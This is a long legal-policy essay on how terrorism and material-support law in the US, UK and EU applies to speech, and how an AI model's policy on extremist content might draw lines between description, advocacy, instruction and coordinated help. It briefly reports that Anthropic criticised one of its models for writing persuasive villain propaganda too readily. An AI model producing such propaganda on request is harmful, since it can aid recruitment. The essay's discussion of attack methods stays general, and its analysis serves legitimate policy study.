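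Al Jazeera's report would have been exempt, because material does not count as terrorist content if someone disseminates it for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. An assessment must determine the "true purpose", so a group cannot escape the rule by calling its channel a news agency. The exemption also covers polemic and controversial views in public debate.

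Critics quoted by EUbusiness in 2021 called these protections empty without real safeguards and judicial control. The regulation does require the authority to give reasons for an order, and hosts that use automated tools to provide human oversight. If the order comes from another member state, the user can ask the host's home authority to review it, which has 72 hours to decide. But an hour is very little time for a host to question an order, and a news post that returns three days later has lost most of its readers. The critics were right that the exemption depends heavily on the official who makes the first assessment.

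The regulation applies only to material that a host makes available to a potentially unlimited audience. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, notes that this excludes private messages, so it would seem to exclude a private conversation with a chatbot too, until the user posts the answer. This limits how much a policy for AI models can borrow from the regulation, because an authority can judge the purpose of the channel where a video appeared, whereas a model does not see where its text will go.

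The exemption is also too broad because its wording covers instruction. A researcher who posted a complete bomb-making manual for other researchers could claim to be exempt, but the manual would be just as useful to an attacker, however admirable the researcher's purpose.

### General knowledge and specific skills

American law defines training as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge, and the Supreme Court has applied this definition even to lessons in international law. A model should teach the public almost any peaceful skill, so for ordinary users the distinction matters when the skill is violence, or recruiting or raising money for a violent group.

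Suppose a user asks why a group turned from bombs to knives. The model might answer that the police had made explosives hard to obtain, and that the group's leaders wanted attacks that followers could carry out without training. The user would understand the group's methods without learning how to use them. The answer would become instruction if it listed materials, quantities, or the order of the steps, or explained how to fix failures or avoid the police.

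General information is harder to separate from practical instruction when the subject is recruitment. A reader who learns that recruiters befriend lonely people before mentioning politics already has a good part of the technique, whereas a reader who learns that explosives need a detonator is still far from being able to build a bomb. If a model refused to explain anything that a recruiter could use, it would have to refuse parents and teachers as well. For persuasion, it is better to draw the line between explaining an approach and producing the messages that carry it out.

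A chatbot can also move from analysis to instruction gradually. A user who receives a general answer can ask about one step, then the next, and then why an attempt failed. Each reply may look like analysis on its own, so a model policy should apply the test to everything the user has learned in the conversation.

### Three laws on instruction

In 1992 James Perry ordered a manual for contract killers from Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher. The next year he followed many of the manual's instructions when he murdered Mildred Horn, her son Trevor and the boy's nurse, Janice Saunders, in a plot by Horn's former husband. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. The trial court dismissed the case, reasoning that *Brandenburg* protected the manual because it did not incite imminent crime.

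In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, reversed that decision. It held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of crime but not teaching its techniques. The judges wrote that the manual was so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present". That phrase suits a chatbot even better than a book, because a chatbot can answer questions.

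The decision depended on Paladin's intent. For the purposes of its motion, the company had conceded that it meant criminals to use the manual, an admission few publishers would make. The court added that a jury could have inferred the same intent from the book's declared aim, its encouragement of murder, its marketing, and its lack of any other real use. The judges assumed that publishers who address a wide audience without such intent would not be liable just because they knew or could foresee that someone might misuse a text.

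Major news organisations had supported Paladin because they feared lawsuits whenever someone copied a crime they had covered. The Fourth Circuit replied that news reporting, however explicit, "could never serve as a basis for aiding and abetting liability", since its evident purpose is to inform. This reasoning strongly protects description. Paladin settled before trial, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

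In 1999, Congress passed a related law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which makes it an offence to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also an offence to give such information to a particular person knowing that they intend to use it for such a crime.

Prosecutors used the second version against Christopher Arthur, who sold manuals and training in what he called wartime tactics. After finding pipe bombs that matched his designs in a customer's home, the FBI sent an informant to him. The informant said that federal firearms agents had visited his house, that they would probably return, and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to defend the house, including with explosives. A jury convicted Arthur, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison,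 20 of them for the teaching.

Arthur argued on appeal that the law was so broad that it was invalid for everyone. Judge Agee (2025), writing for a two-to-one majority in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur*, rejected this. He reasoned that teaching someone to make a bomb, while knowing that he plans to kill with it, is much like handing him the bomb. He also read the law as requiring the speaker to know about a specific recipient's plan at the time of the teaching, so an author who sends a book to ten people and hears afterwards that one of them plans an attack has committed no offence.

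The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025) quotes at length from Judge Gregory's dissent. He objected that the law punishes speakers for what their listeners intend. Speakers can only guess at other people's intentions, and courts sometimes let juries infer knowledge from a failure to investigate. He imagined a professor lecturing on combustion to an audience that includes someone whose T-shirt suggests a taste for violence. He also cited a 1997 Justice Department report that found anyone could easily obtain instructions for making bombs.

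The professor is not a convincing example, because the statute requires knowledge and a T-shirt gives grounds only for suspicion. Gregory's wider worry is more convincing. In the passages that Agee quotes, the informant never says that he wants to kill anyone, only that he wants to be ready, yet the majority describes this as telling Arthur that he wanted to kill the agents. That was a reasonable reading after three hours of talk about explosives. But it shows that "knowledge" can rest on a remark whose meaning depends on context, and a chatbot will often have only such a remark to judge by. Because a mistaken refusal sends nobody to prison, a model can reasonably refuse on weaker evidence than a jury needs.

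Section 58 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2000* goes further by punishing readers. It covers anyone who collects, records, possesses or views online information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. The courts have narrowed the phrase. In *K v Regina*, the Court of Appeal held in 2008 that the information must offer practical assistance, so a document that only encourages terrorism is not covered. The House of Lords added in 2009 that it must be of practical use specifically to a terrorist, not just to people in general, so a railway timetable is presumably excluded.

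Section 58 does not require prosecutors to prove a terrorist purpose, but a defendant can offer a reasonable excuse. Since 2019 the Act has expressly counted journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses. In *AY, R. v*, Lord Justice Hughes (2010) considered the case of a man who had two explosives and terrorism handbooks and two instructional videos, and who said he had collected them to help Somalis defend themselves. Hughes refused to keep that explanation from the jury, as the prosecution wanted, reasoning that an excuse nearly always involves a purpose. His examples were a research student writing a thesis on insurgency and a bomb-disposal expert preparing a class. But he accepted that the more dangerous the information, the harder it will be to excuse having it.

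| Rule | Who may be liable | What the text must contain | Whose purpose matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 842(p), intent version | Teacher or distributor | Information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | The speaker's |
| 842(p), knowledge version | Teacher or distributor | The same | The recipient's, if the speaker knows it |
| *Rice v. Paladin* | Publisher, in a civil suit | Detailed instruction that assisted a crime | The speaker's |
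| Section 58 | Reader or collector | Information of practical use to a terrorist | The reader's, but only as an excuse |

The British test of content is the best starting point for a model policy, because a model can apply it to its own draft. The speaker's intent is of little use as a test for a chatbot, whose answers could cause harm even though it intends none. The recipient's purpose matters when the user reveals it, and the model should then withhold even ordinary information that would advance a harmful plan. A user who reveals no purpose may still have a harmful one, so the model must refuse to give anyone practical instruction in attacks. That includes Hughes's bomb-disposal expert, because the model cannot verify the excuse the expert could give a jury.

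British users have a further reason to want this limit. Under Section 58, if a chatbot's answer counts as a document or record, a curious teenager could be prosecuted just for reading an overly helpful one.

### Difficult requests

A reporter pastes in a statement in which Islamic State claims a bombing, and asks whether it is genuine. The model can help because the statement already exists and the reporter wants to test it. It can translate the statement, compare its style with earlier claims and point out details that conflict with the known facts. The answer should make clear that the text alone cannot establish authorship, and that even a genuine statement may claim an attack the group did not commit. The reporter does not need to show a press card, because the same answer would suit a victim's relative. A request to make the statement more convincing would be different, because the model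 would be writing the group's propaganda.

A content moderator may send a model hundreds of posts and ask which break a platform's rules. Whether answering counts as assistance depends on the output, and a label gives nobody a new ability, however dangerous the post. The model should apply the platform's own definitions and give a short reason for each label, which Facebook's moderators in the Al Jazeera case did not have to do. It should not copy out any working instructions from the posts. It should label a caption like "Ooh" as "unclear" and refer the post to a person who reads the language.

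When a student asks why a group's recruitment works, the model should explain it properly. It can discuss friendship, status, grievance and money, and why most people who see the appeals ignore them. Its response should depend on whether the user wants an explanation or words to use on someone. If the student then mentions a cousin who has just lost his job, and asks what to say to interest him in the group, the model should refuse to write a recruitment pitch. It can still explain how relatives might notice and respond to a recruiter, which would help if the student was worried about the cousin and phrased the question badly.

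Supplying the address for a group's donations works as instruction, even though the address is a single fact, because its main use is to send money, the plainest form of material support. Journalists and bank staff have legitimate reasons to ask about such addresses, and how the model responds to them depends on who supplies the address. If a bank employee already has one and wants to know whether it is sanctioned, the model can help check it against the official list. If the user has none, the model can explain how the group raises money and what governments have seized, without giving the address.

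A user who asks for a summary of a training manual may be a historian, and may already have the whole text. A good summary of a rambling manual can still be more useful to an attacker than the original, because it can pick out the steps that work, whereas a summary of a speech adds little for someone who has the speech. The risk depends on how much practical detail the summary keeps. It can cover who wrote the manual and when, its subjects, its assumed readers and how its ideology compares with that of other groups, but it should leave out materials, quantities and procedures. When the judges in *Rice* had to show what was in Paladin's book, they described it chapter by chapter and quoted some passages, but cut parts of the quotations to reduce the danger to the public. A model should cut more than they did, because the judges needed the details to decide a lawsuit and a historian can usually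 manage without them.

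## Advocacy for a proscribed group

An advocate for the PKK, unlike a historian of it, takes the group's side. Some advocates argue for its goals, such as Kurdish self-government, or argue that the State Department should take the PKK off its list of terrorist organizations. Others praise the group or its violence, for instance by calling a bombing heroic, or try to recruit for it. A single pamphlet can do all of this, but the law does not treat each part alike, and a model policy shouldn't either.

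If an American has no contact with the PKK, the First Amendment clearly protects arguing for Kurdish self-government or for delisting the group, since the latter asks the government to reverse a decision. Praise is also lawful unless it amounts to incitement under *Brandenburg*. An essay calling an old bombing glorious does not meet that standard.

The First Amendment probably protects a general appeal to unknown readers to "join the struggle", but recruiting a particular person may violate Section 2339B. The statute forbids providing "personnel", which can mean someone other than oneself. A man who persuades his cousin to enlist in the PKK, and tells him whom to meet at the border, may be providing personnel even if nobody in the group asked him to. The exemption for people who act entirely independently of the group may not protect him, because the cousin will be working under the PKK's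 direction. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), a case about child pornography, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly distinguished proposing a particular crime from advocating crime in the abstract.

### Tarek Mehanna's translations

Tarek Mehanna was a 21-year-old American living with his parents in Massachusetts when he flew to the Middle East with two associates in February 2004. The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *United States of America v. Tarek Mehanna* (2013) describes the trip. One associate soon went home. Mehanna and the other went on to Yemen with the name of a man who was supposed to get them into a terrorist training camp. The man told them the camps had disappeared since the September 2001 attacks, and Mehanna gave up after a week. He later said he had gone to Yemen to study, and he had toured a school there, but his associates testified that the plan was to train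 and then fight American soldiers in Iraq.

In 2005 Mehanna began translating Arabic material, including some of al-Qaeda's own media, into English and posting it on at-Tibyan, a website for people sympathetic to al-Qaeda. Translation is normally description, but someone who chooses texts because they promote jihad, and translates them for readers who already lean that way, is advocating through that choice.

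Prosecutors charged Mehanna with four terrorism offences and three connected with lying to investigators. On the three charges of material support, they gave the jury two possible grounds for conviction: that he had tried to supply himself and others to al-Qaeda as recruits by going to Yemen, and that his translations were a service to al-Qaeda. The fourth terrorism charge, conspiracy to kill people abroad, rested only on the Yemen trip. After a trial of about 37 days, the jury convicted him on all seven charges without saying which ground it had accepted. In April 2012 he was sentenced to seventeen and a half years in prison. His supporters said the government was persecuting him for his speech, according to *Applying the Holder Standard to Speech That Provides Material Support to Terrorism* (Pochon, 2013).

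The trial judge had told the jurors that independent advocacy was not a crime, even if it advanced al-Qaeda's goals. They could convict only if Mehanna had acted in coordination with al-Qaeda or at its direction. On appeal, Mehanna complained that the judge had never defined coordination, but the First Circuit thought it was enough that the judge had repeatedly explained what did not count as coordination. Mehanna had also wanted the jury to be told that a conviction required a "direct connection" to al-Qaeda. The court held that neither the statute nor *Humanitarian Law Project* requires one. This suggests that someone can coordinate with a group through an intermediary, which partly answers a question the Supreme Court had declined to address.

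The First Circuit did not examine whether the evidence showed that Mehanna had coordinated his translations with al-Qaeda. Under *Griffin v. United States* (1991), if jurors were offered several grounds for conviction and one lacked evidence, the conviction stands as long as the evidence supports another, because the court assumes that jurors could see the lack of evidence for themselves. An appeal court may have to reverse if one of the grounds was wrong in law, since jurors cannot be expected to notice a legal mistake. The judges found ample evidence for the Yemen ground and upheld the convictions in November 2013. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2014.

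The jurors may therefore have convicted Mehanna partly for speech that the First Amendment protects. The government argued that they had probably relied on his trip to Yemen throughout, because the conspiracy-to-kill conviction could have no other basis. That seems likely, but it gives other translators little assurance that their work is protected.

A commentary on the legal site Lawfare concluded that the case would not be the important free speech precedent that many had expected. Margulies (2013), in *The First Circuit and the First Amendment*, thought the decision offered more guidance than that suggests. He has a point about the jury instructions, which other judges can copy. But the decision offers almost no guidance on the difficult question of which facts prove coordination. A translator risks prison if he takes orders from al-Qaeda, but not if he has no links to it. It is unclear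 whether translating al-Qaeda's videos at the request of a forum administrator who knows someone in the group would count as coordination.

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing admiration for al-Qaeda, but prosecutors can still use lawful praise to prove intent. They used Mehanna's "love" for Osama bin Laden and his delight in videos of suicide bombings as evidence of why he had gone to Yemen, and the First Circuit accepted this.

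### British law on support and encouragement

In Britain, someone who has never met a member of a proscribed organisation can commit a serious crime by speaking well of it, because the offences also cover people who do not coordinate with the group.

| Offence | What it covers | State of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 12(1) | Inviting support for a proscribed organisation | Knowing that the words invite support | 14 years |
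| Terrorism Act 2000, section 12(1A) | Expressing an opinion or belief that supports the organisation | Knowing that it does, and being reckless about encouraging others to support it | 14 years |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 13 | Wearing or displaying something in public that arouses reasonable suspicion of membership or support | No need to intend or foresee the suspicion | 6 months |
| Terrorism Act 2006, section 1 | Publishing a statement that a reasonable person would probably take as encouraging terrorism | Intending to encourage terrorism, or being reckless about it | 15 years |

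Parliament added section 12(1A) in 2019 because of a case about the Islamist preacher Anjem Choudary. In 2016 the Court of Appeal had interpreted "support" to include mere approval, but held that people who only stated their own approval were not inviting support from others. The UK Supreme Court's *R v ABJ (Appellant); R v BDN (Appellant)* (2026) recounts that a senior police officer told MPs Choudary had stayed within the law for years by inspiring support without inviting it.

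That judgment, from February 2026, concerned two people charged under the new offence. On 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel, a young woman known as ABJ told a rally in Brighton that "yesterday was a victory" and called the breakout from Gaza beautiful. Nine days later, a man known as BDN stood outside Downing Street with a placard calling Hamas "the vanguard of the Resistance", a phrase the placard attributed to the historian Avi Shlaim, and announced that he supported armed resistance. Neither had stood trial when the court ruled. ABJ said in her defence that she did not know Hamas was mainly responsible for the attack, and BDN said he had been defending a people's right to resist. Both speeches would be protected advocacy in the United States.

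The UK Supreme Court held that the offence is compatible with the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. It said prosecutors must prove that the words, as people would reasonably understand them, support the organisation itself, so someone can call for a united Ireland without supporting the IRA. Prosecutors must also prove that the speaker knew the words supported the organisation, was aware of a risk that the intended audience would be encouraged to support it too, and took that risk unreasonably. They need not prove that the speaker knew the organisation was proscribed. The Administrative Court Blog's *Proportionality by the back door* (2026) notes that the court also invited trial judges to be "robust" in stopping weak cases.

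The distinction between a cause and an organisation works well for an essay, where the writer has room to be clear, but is much harder to apply to slogans and short speeches. ABJ never named Hamas, but the court said an implied reference can be enough. The offence also depends on the audience. Lord Reed, who wrote the judgment, thought a professor who argued in a seminar for delisting a group would create hardly any risk of winning supporters for it. The same words might create a considerable risk at a rally, and a chatbot asked to write them often has no information about where the user will deliver them.

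Section 10 of the 2000 Act bars prosecution under sections 11 to 13 for anything done in relation to a formal application to remove a group from the list, but it may not protect a newspaper article with no application behind it. In 2018 a minister gave examples of the new offence's scope, saying it would be lawful to say that a group is not in fact concerned in terrorism, but unlawful to praise its attacks and call for delisting so that people in Britain could copy them. Most real articles fall between these examples, such as one arguing that the PKK deserves delisting because it fought Islamic State.

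The encouragement offence in the Terrorism Act 2006 applies whether or not an organisation is involved. Glorifying terrorism counts as indirect encouragement if readers could reasonably infer that they should imitate it in present circumstances. Admiring the suffragettes' arson attacks in a history book would not meet this test, but admiring them in a leaflet about a local arms factory might. This test is a better guide to danger than whether a text supports an organisation, because it concerns what readers might do.

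Another reason to restrict praise of violence is that it can undermine the dignity of victims. In *Leroy v France* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights took this into account when considering praise for the September 2001 attacks, and Dignity & Democracy (2026), a site hosted by the University of Exeter, notes that the UK Supreme Court considered this in *ABJ*. The victims' families suffer that harm even if the praise persuades nobody. This harm is a risky basis for imprisoning people, since so much political speech hurts someone, but a company could reasonably give it weight.

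### Palestine Action

Palestine Action was a British campaign against companies it linked to the Israeli military, especially the arms manufacturer Elbit Systems. It carried out 385 actions over five years. Officials assessed three of them as terrorism, all because of serious damage to property, according to the Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). On 20 June 2025 activists broke into the air force base at Brize Norton and damaged two military aircraft. That same day the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, decided to proscribe the group, and the ban took effect on 5 July.

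Protesters responded with signs reading "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action." Although the first sentence remains lawful in Britain, people can now be arrested for displaying the second. Police had made more than 3,600 arrests linked to support for the group by June 2026. *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (Tobin, 2026) reports, citing Home Office figures, that this was over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since September 2001. The total had passed 4,000 by November. These figures count arrests, not convictions, and in June more than 700 cases were still before the courts of England and Wales.

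Huda Ammori, who co-founded Palestine Action, challenged the ban. In February 2026 the High Court held it unlawful, partly because the group's terrorist acts were not on a large enough scale to justify such severe restrictions on speech. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in June. It accepted that many law-abiding people might stop speaking about Gaza for fear of seeming to support the group. But it gave more weight to the group's escalating campaign, its secret cells and a manual that encouraged members to use sledgehammers, and it deferred heavily to the Home Secretary on the threat. The judges conceded that her decision "may have been borderline".

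Ammori also complained of unequal treatment, because the government had not proscribed the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, or an animal rights campaign that caused about £1 million of damage. The Court of Appeal replied that officials had not assessed any of those groups as concerned in terrorism, and that the evidence did not show that they had committed it. The first half of this reply is rather circular, because Ammori was complaining about how the government chose its targets.

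Green, in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, objects that Britain has now added broad ministerial powers to an already broad law. The comparison with *Humanitarian Law Project* supports him, because the American justices also deferred to the government on national security but left independent advocacy legal. In Britain, a proscription that the judges themselves thought might be borderline made a cardboard sign evidence of a terrorism offence.

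The UK Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on 4 and 5 November 2026 and reserved its judgment, so the ban remains in force. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) summarises the arguments. Ammori's lawyer stressed how few of the group's actions met the definition of terrorism, and the government replied that serious damage to property was enough. Jewish organisations made submissions on both sides. Two said the group had attacked Jewish charities and businesses. A coalition that campaigns for Palestinian rights called the claim that the group had targeted Jews a "fundamental fallacy".

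### Whether a model should write lawful praise

Anthropic forbids customers from promoting terrorism, and OpenAI tells its models not to praise violent extremist agendas. Both rules cover some speech that is legal in the United States.

An AI company can respond that it has much the same right to decide what its product writes as a newspaper has to turn down an article praising a bombing. That right makes refusing lawful in the United States, but not necessarily wise. The comparison also slightly favors the company, because readers hold a newspaper partly responsible for what it prints, but few people would treat a debate speech that ChatGPT wrote for a student as OpenAI's opinion.

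Scale is a better reason to refuse. An admirer might write a few tributes a month, whereas a model could write thousands, in many languages, each adapted to a different reader. Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation has found that the country's terrorist threat now comes mainly from people who act alone after being drawn in online. They may never deal with a group, so a rule that covers only help coordinated with one would miss much of what influences them.

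It is less clear that a shortage of text was limiting the propagandists. The police officer who asked Parliament for the new offence was worried about charismatic speakers who used their profile to inspire people. A chatbot can't give someone a following by writing their speeches. A company can also deal with mass production by looking for accounts that request hundreds of variations on a tribute, without refusing requests for a single speech.

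Defenders of refusal also argue that users lose little, because they can still write the praise themselves. That is true of a slogan, but a Kurdish refugee who wants to defend the PKK's record of fighting Islamic State in a local newspaper may lose a good deal. If English is the refugee's third language and the model will help whoever writes the opposing article, the refusal affects who wins the argument.

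The case against refusing is strongest for groups with political wings, such as Hezbollah. A user who wants a paragraph saying that Hezbollah's clinics and members of parliament served their district well is praising a proscribed group, but not for anything violent. One reply is that praise for the clinics improves the fighters' reputation. This is the legitimacy argument from *Humanitarian Law Project*, and it would also count against a historian's favourable findings.

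A model may also refuse requests about some causes more often than others. It may decline to praise a militia but write a warm tribute to an army that has killed far more civilians. Unequal results can be fair because groups behave differently, but only if the model applies the same test to everyone and refuses to celebrate a massacre whichever side carried it out. A company can check this by swapping the names in a request and comparing the answers.

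Delisting is also an ordinary political question. The United States has taken the FARC and HTS off its list of foreign terrorist organizations, and two British courts disagreed this year about whether Palestine Action belonged on Britain's list. A model that refused to argue for delisting would treat the current list as beyond dispute. Someone could use a delisting article as cover for praising attacks, but the minister's examples from 2018 suggest that a careful reader can usually distinguish arguing for delisting from praising attacks.

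A model should therefore write arguments for a group's goals and for delisting it, and accurate praise for its peaceful work. It should decline to celebrate attacks on people or suggest that readers imitate them, although an American could lawfully publish both. This would rule out very little political argument, because someone can defend a cause, or even a decision to take up arms, without celebrating the deaths of particular victims. Neither company would need to change its wording, since a clinic is not a violent extremist agenda and praising one does not promote terrorism. British users would need a warning, because section 12(1A) can cover praise for a group's peaceful work.

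### Five requests

Suppose a user asks for an opinion piece arguing that the United States should delist the Tamil Tigers. The model should write it well. There is a good case to make, since Sri Lanka defeated the group in 2009. The article can acknowledge the group's assassinations and the truck bomb, which will probably make it more persuasive. If a British user wants a similar article about Palestine Action, the model can argue that the ban is disproportionate, as the High Court held. It should tell the user that adding a declaration of support for the group could be a crime.

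A debate speech defending Hezbollah's refusal to disarm should argue only that side, as the exercise requires. The model can write that Hezbollah's supporters see its weapons as a deterrent against Israel and do not trust the Lebanese army to replace them. It shouldn't insert a condemnation into the speech, though it can offer the opposing case separately. If the user asks for a line calling rocket attacks on towns glorious, the model can leave it out without weakening the case against disarmament.

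A villain's monologue is harder, because a novelist and a recruiter may both want it to persuade, and Anthropic has criticised one of its models for writing such text too readily. The model can write a speech that belongs to its scene, addressed to another character and shaped by the speaker's vanity or grief. It can also suggest an invented group, which would work just as well for most novelists. The Terrorism Act 2006 also takes context into account. A publisher who did not intend to encourage terrorism has a defence if the statement clearly did not express the publisher's own views. The model's answer would change if the user asked it to remove the character names and add a date and a meeting place.

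How a model should respond to a request for an obituary depends on what the user wants it for. A newspaper's obituary of a Hezbollah leader describes him and can report that supporters mourned him. A mother might instead want a eulogy for a son killed while fighting for the PKK. The model can write about his childhood, his kindness to his sisters and why he said he was leaving, because loving someone is not the same as supporting the organisation he joined. It should decline to add a call for other young men to follow him, because that line is the most likely to do harm and the eulogy loses little without it.

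A model should refuse to write a recruitment pamphlet for a proscribed group that attacks people, even if the user has no contact with the group and could lawfully hand it out in Chicago. The pamphlet's purpose is to bring in members, and a teacher or novelist who needs an example can use an annotated extract from an existing one. The model can write a leaflet for a British user inviting people to a lawful march against the ban on Palestine Action, because this is not recruitment for the group, even if many of the marchers admire it. The leaflet should leave out the words "I support Palestine Action".

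## Help given to a group or in coordination with it

In the United States, an admirer can lawfully write a pamphlet praising the PKK independently, but writing it on the orders of the PKK's press office can be a crime. Whether help counts as coordinated assistance depends on who receives it, who directs it and what the helper knows. The offence under Section 2339B does not require help to be tailored to the group's particular needs, but tailoring still matters because people rarely tailor work for a group they have never dealt with, and because tailored help is more useful to the group.

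| Part | In a prosecution under Section 2339B | What a model might see |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The group, or people the helper believes are acting for it | "Our movement", a letterhead, donation details |
| Direction | The group orders the work or arranges it with the helper | Pasted instructions, an official who must approve the draft |
| Knowledge | That the group is designated, or that it engages or has engaged in terrorism | Public facts about the group, and whatever the user reveals |
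| Tailoring | Possible evidence of coordination | Internal figures, names, plans and deadlines |

A policy for an AI model has to cover both help given by the user and help given by the model itself. A volunteer who uses Claude to polish Hezbollah's newsletter is helping Hezbollah, with Claude as a tool. If the user is Hezbollah's own press officer, the model is helping the group directly, which raises the separate question of the company's liability.

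### Osadzinski's copying program

In 2019 Thomas Osadzinski, a computer science student in Chicago, wrote a program that copied Islamic State (ISIS) videos from the messaging service Telegram, sorted them and republished them, so that they would remain available when platforms deleted the originals. One of his channels held more than 17,000 files.

According to the court, the people Osadzinski shared the program with were undercover FBI operatives. He spent hours over several days teaching one of them to run it. Another asked him to explain it step by step so that the operative could translate the instructions for "the brothers" in ISIS, and Osadzinski agreed. He also wrote a manual with screenshots of the code. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to provide services to ISIS, so it did not matter that the help had gone to the FBI. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to seven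 and a half years in prison, although the sentencing guidelines recommended twenty.

Scudder (2024) wrote the Seventh Circuit's opinion upholding the conviction in *United States of America v. Thomas Osadzinski*. He was willing to assume that everything Osadzinski had done, including writing the code, was speech. The court still upheld the conviction because the trial judge had told the jurors that independent advocacy is lawful and that they could convict only if Osadzinski had acted in coordination with ISIS or at its direction. Scudder also thought the program was clearly a "service", since Osadzinski had used specialised training to build it and then taught others to use it.

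The difficult part of the case concerns the propaganda video *Inside 8*, in which ISIS urges its supporters to spread its media and to open three new accounts whenever a platform closes one. Osadzinski repeated the slogan to an agent and began following it. His lawyers objected that if a general call for support counts as direction, anyone who watches the video and then shares ISIS material is acting under the group's direction. Scudder agreed that such a reading would be unconstitutional and rejected it, but he then relied on the fact that Osadzinski had acted on what he took to be "a solemn directive" from the group.

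The opinion is more convincing where it relies on other facts. Osadzinski had added English subtitles to two ISIS videos and narrated a third. He suggested that the group's media offices give him access to their channels so that he could organise them, and he taught the program to someone who said he would pass it on to members. These were offers of specific help to particular people. Scudder did not say how much coordination is needed, because he thought this case clearly involved enough.

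A later case suggests that a group's public call for attacks is weak evidence that it directed any one attacker. Akayed Ullah set off a pipe bomb in a New York subway passage in December 2017 and said he had done it on behalf of ISIS. In *United States v. Ullah*, Pérez considered whether an attack inspired by the group's broadcast propaganda amounted to material support to the group. Beck, Edwards and colleagues (2026) write that the Second Circuit's April 2026 decision limited a key counterterrorism tool of the Justice Department. It would be strange to require stronger evidence of coordination with the group for a bombing than for a reposted video.

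The case of Ashraf Al Safoo, also from Chicago, is a clearer example of someone working under a group's direction. He helped lead the Khattab Media Foundation, an online organisation that had sworn allegiance to ISIS. According to the Justice Department, its members made videos, articles and infographics at the direction of ISIS and in coordination with it. The news agency JNS reports that he was sentenced to 25 years in prison.

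A model asked to write a program like Osadzinski's usually has no reason to refuse. Journalists, researchers and war-crimes investigators also need to save videos before platforms delete them, and they would use the same kind of script to download a Telegram channel. The model should stop helping if the user says the copies are meant to keep the group's channels running, or asks for a version that members can use. Code that republishes each video automatically and moves to a new account after every ban deserves more suspicion than code that saves the files to a disk, because archiving videos doesn't require evading moderators.

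### Javed Iqbal and Al-Manar

Unlike Osadzinski, Javed Iqbal made nothing himself and only transmitted other people's words. His small satellite television business in New York carried channels that included Al-Manar, Hezbollah's station. The Treasury put Al-Manar on its sanctions list in March 2006, and federal agents arrested Iqbal that August. Prosecutors first charged him with breaking the sanctions and later with providing material support to Hezbollah. He pleaded guilty to the material-support charge in December 2008, and the following April a judge sentenced him to 69 months in prison.

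Civil liberties lawyers objected that the government was punishing a man for distributing news. Their argument was reasonable under the sanctions law, which exempts "informational materials" from abroad, but the material-support charge fell under Section 2339B, which has no such exemption. Because Iqbal pleaded guilty, no appeals court considered whether the First Amendment protected him.

The prosecution treated transmitting Al-Manar as a service to Hezbollah, whatever the programmes contained. An hour of cooking or children's programmes would have counted as much as a speech by Hezbollah's leader. In the incitement cases, by contrast, liability depends on the words used. The prosecution's reasoning does not apply to viewers, since they gave Hezbollah nothing by watching.

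Al-Manar paid Iqbal's company to carry its broadcasts. A television critic who described the same broadcasts, or a scholar who quoted them at length, would have had no such arrangement. A chatbot that summarises an Al-Manar report for a curious user is closer to the critic, while an AI system that keeps Al-Manar's website online is closer to Iqbal.

### The cook at the militants' camp

The Supreme Court has agreed to consider how much help is enough to be "material". The case concerns Izuchukwu Ozurumba, a Nigerian who had struggled to make a living selling clothes. In 2022 he took a job as a cook without knowing that the camp where he would work belonged to the Unknown Gunmen, who are probably Igbo separatists. He made three meals a day for the group's 15 to 17 leaders there. After he learned what the group did, they refused to let him leave, and they paid him nothing for about three of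 his six months there. He escaped during a shopping trip and eventually reached the United States.

An immigration judge denied asylum to Ozurumba, a Nigerian who had worked as a cook in a camp run by violent separatists, on the ground that the meals were material support. The government deported him in April 2025, and five months later the Fourth Circuit ruled in his favour. On 13 October 2026 the Supreme Court granted the government's request to review the case, *Blanche v. Ozurumba* (*Order List*, 2026). Howe and Dallas (2026), in *Court grants cases on DOGE data dispute, prisoners' rights* on SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, write that the issue is whether this work qualifies as "material support" under federal immigration law. Chung (2026), in *US Supreme Court to hear asylum fight involving Nigerian cook*, reports that the justices should rule by the end of June.

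The statute at issue is the Immigration and Nationality Act, at 8 U.S.C. 1182(a)(3)(B)(iv)(VI), not Section 2339B. It bars people from the country rather than imprisoning them. It applies when a person knows, or "reasonably should know", that their act gives material support, and it gives examples of such support without defining the term. An immigration judge can decide in a single case that an unlisted group is a terrorist organisation, as happened with the Unknown Gunmen.

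In *Izuchukwu Ozurumba v. Pamela Jo Bondi*, Wynn (2025), writing for two of the three judges on a Fourth Circuit panel, held that support is material only if it is substantial enough on its own to help the group carry out its terrorist activities. A group could readily use any of the statute's examples, such as safe houses, false papers or money, in an attack. Ozurumba had only cooked lunch with the group's own groceries, which did not improve its public standing.

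Judge Richardson dissented. Congress wrote one clause about support for terrorist activity and another about support to a terrorist organisation, so he reasoned that the second must cover help with no link to an attack. By his count, Ozurumba had cooked about 8,000 meals, and feeding the leaders saved them time, energy and money. He did not think that all help counts, and gave the example of someone who sells a terrorist a hot dog, but he wrote that Ozurumba had been "a private chef".

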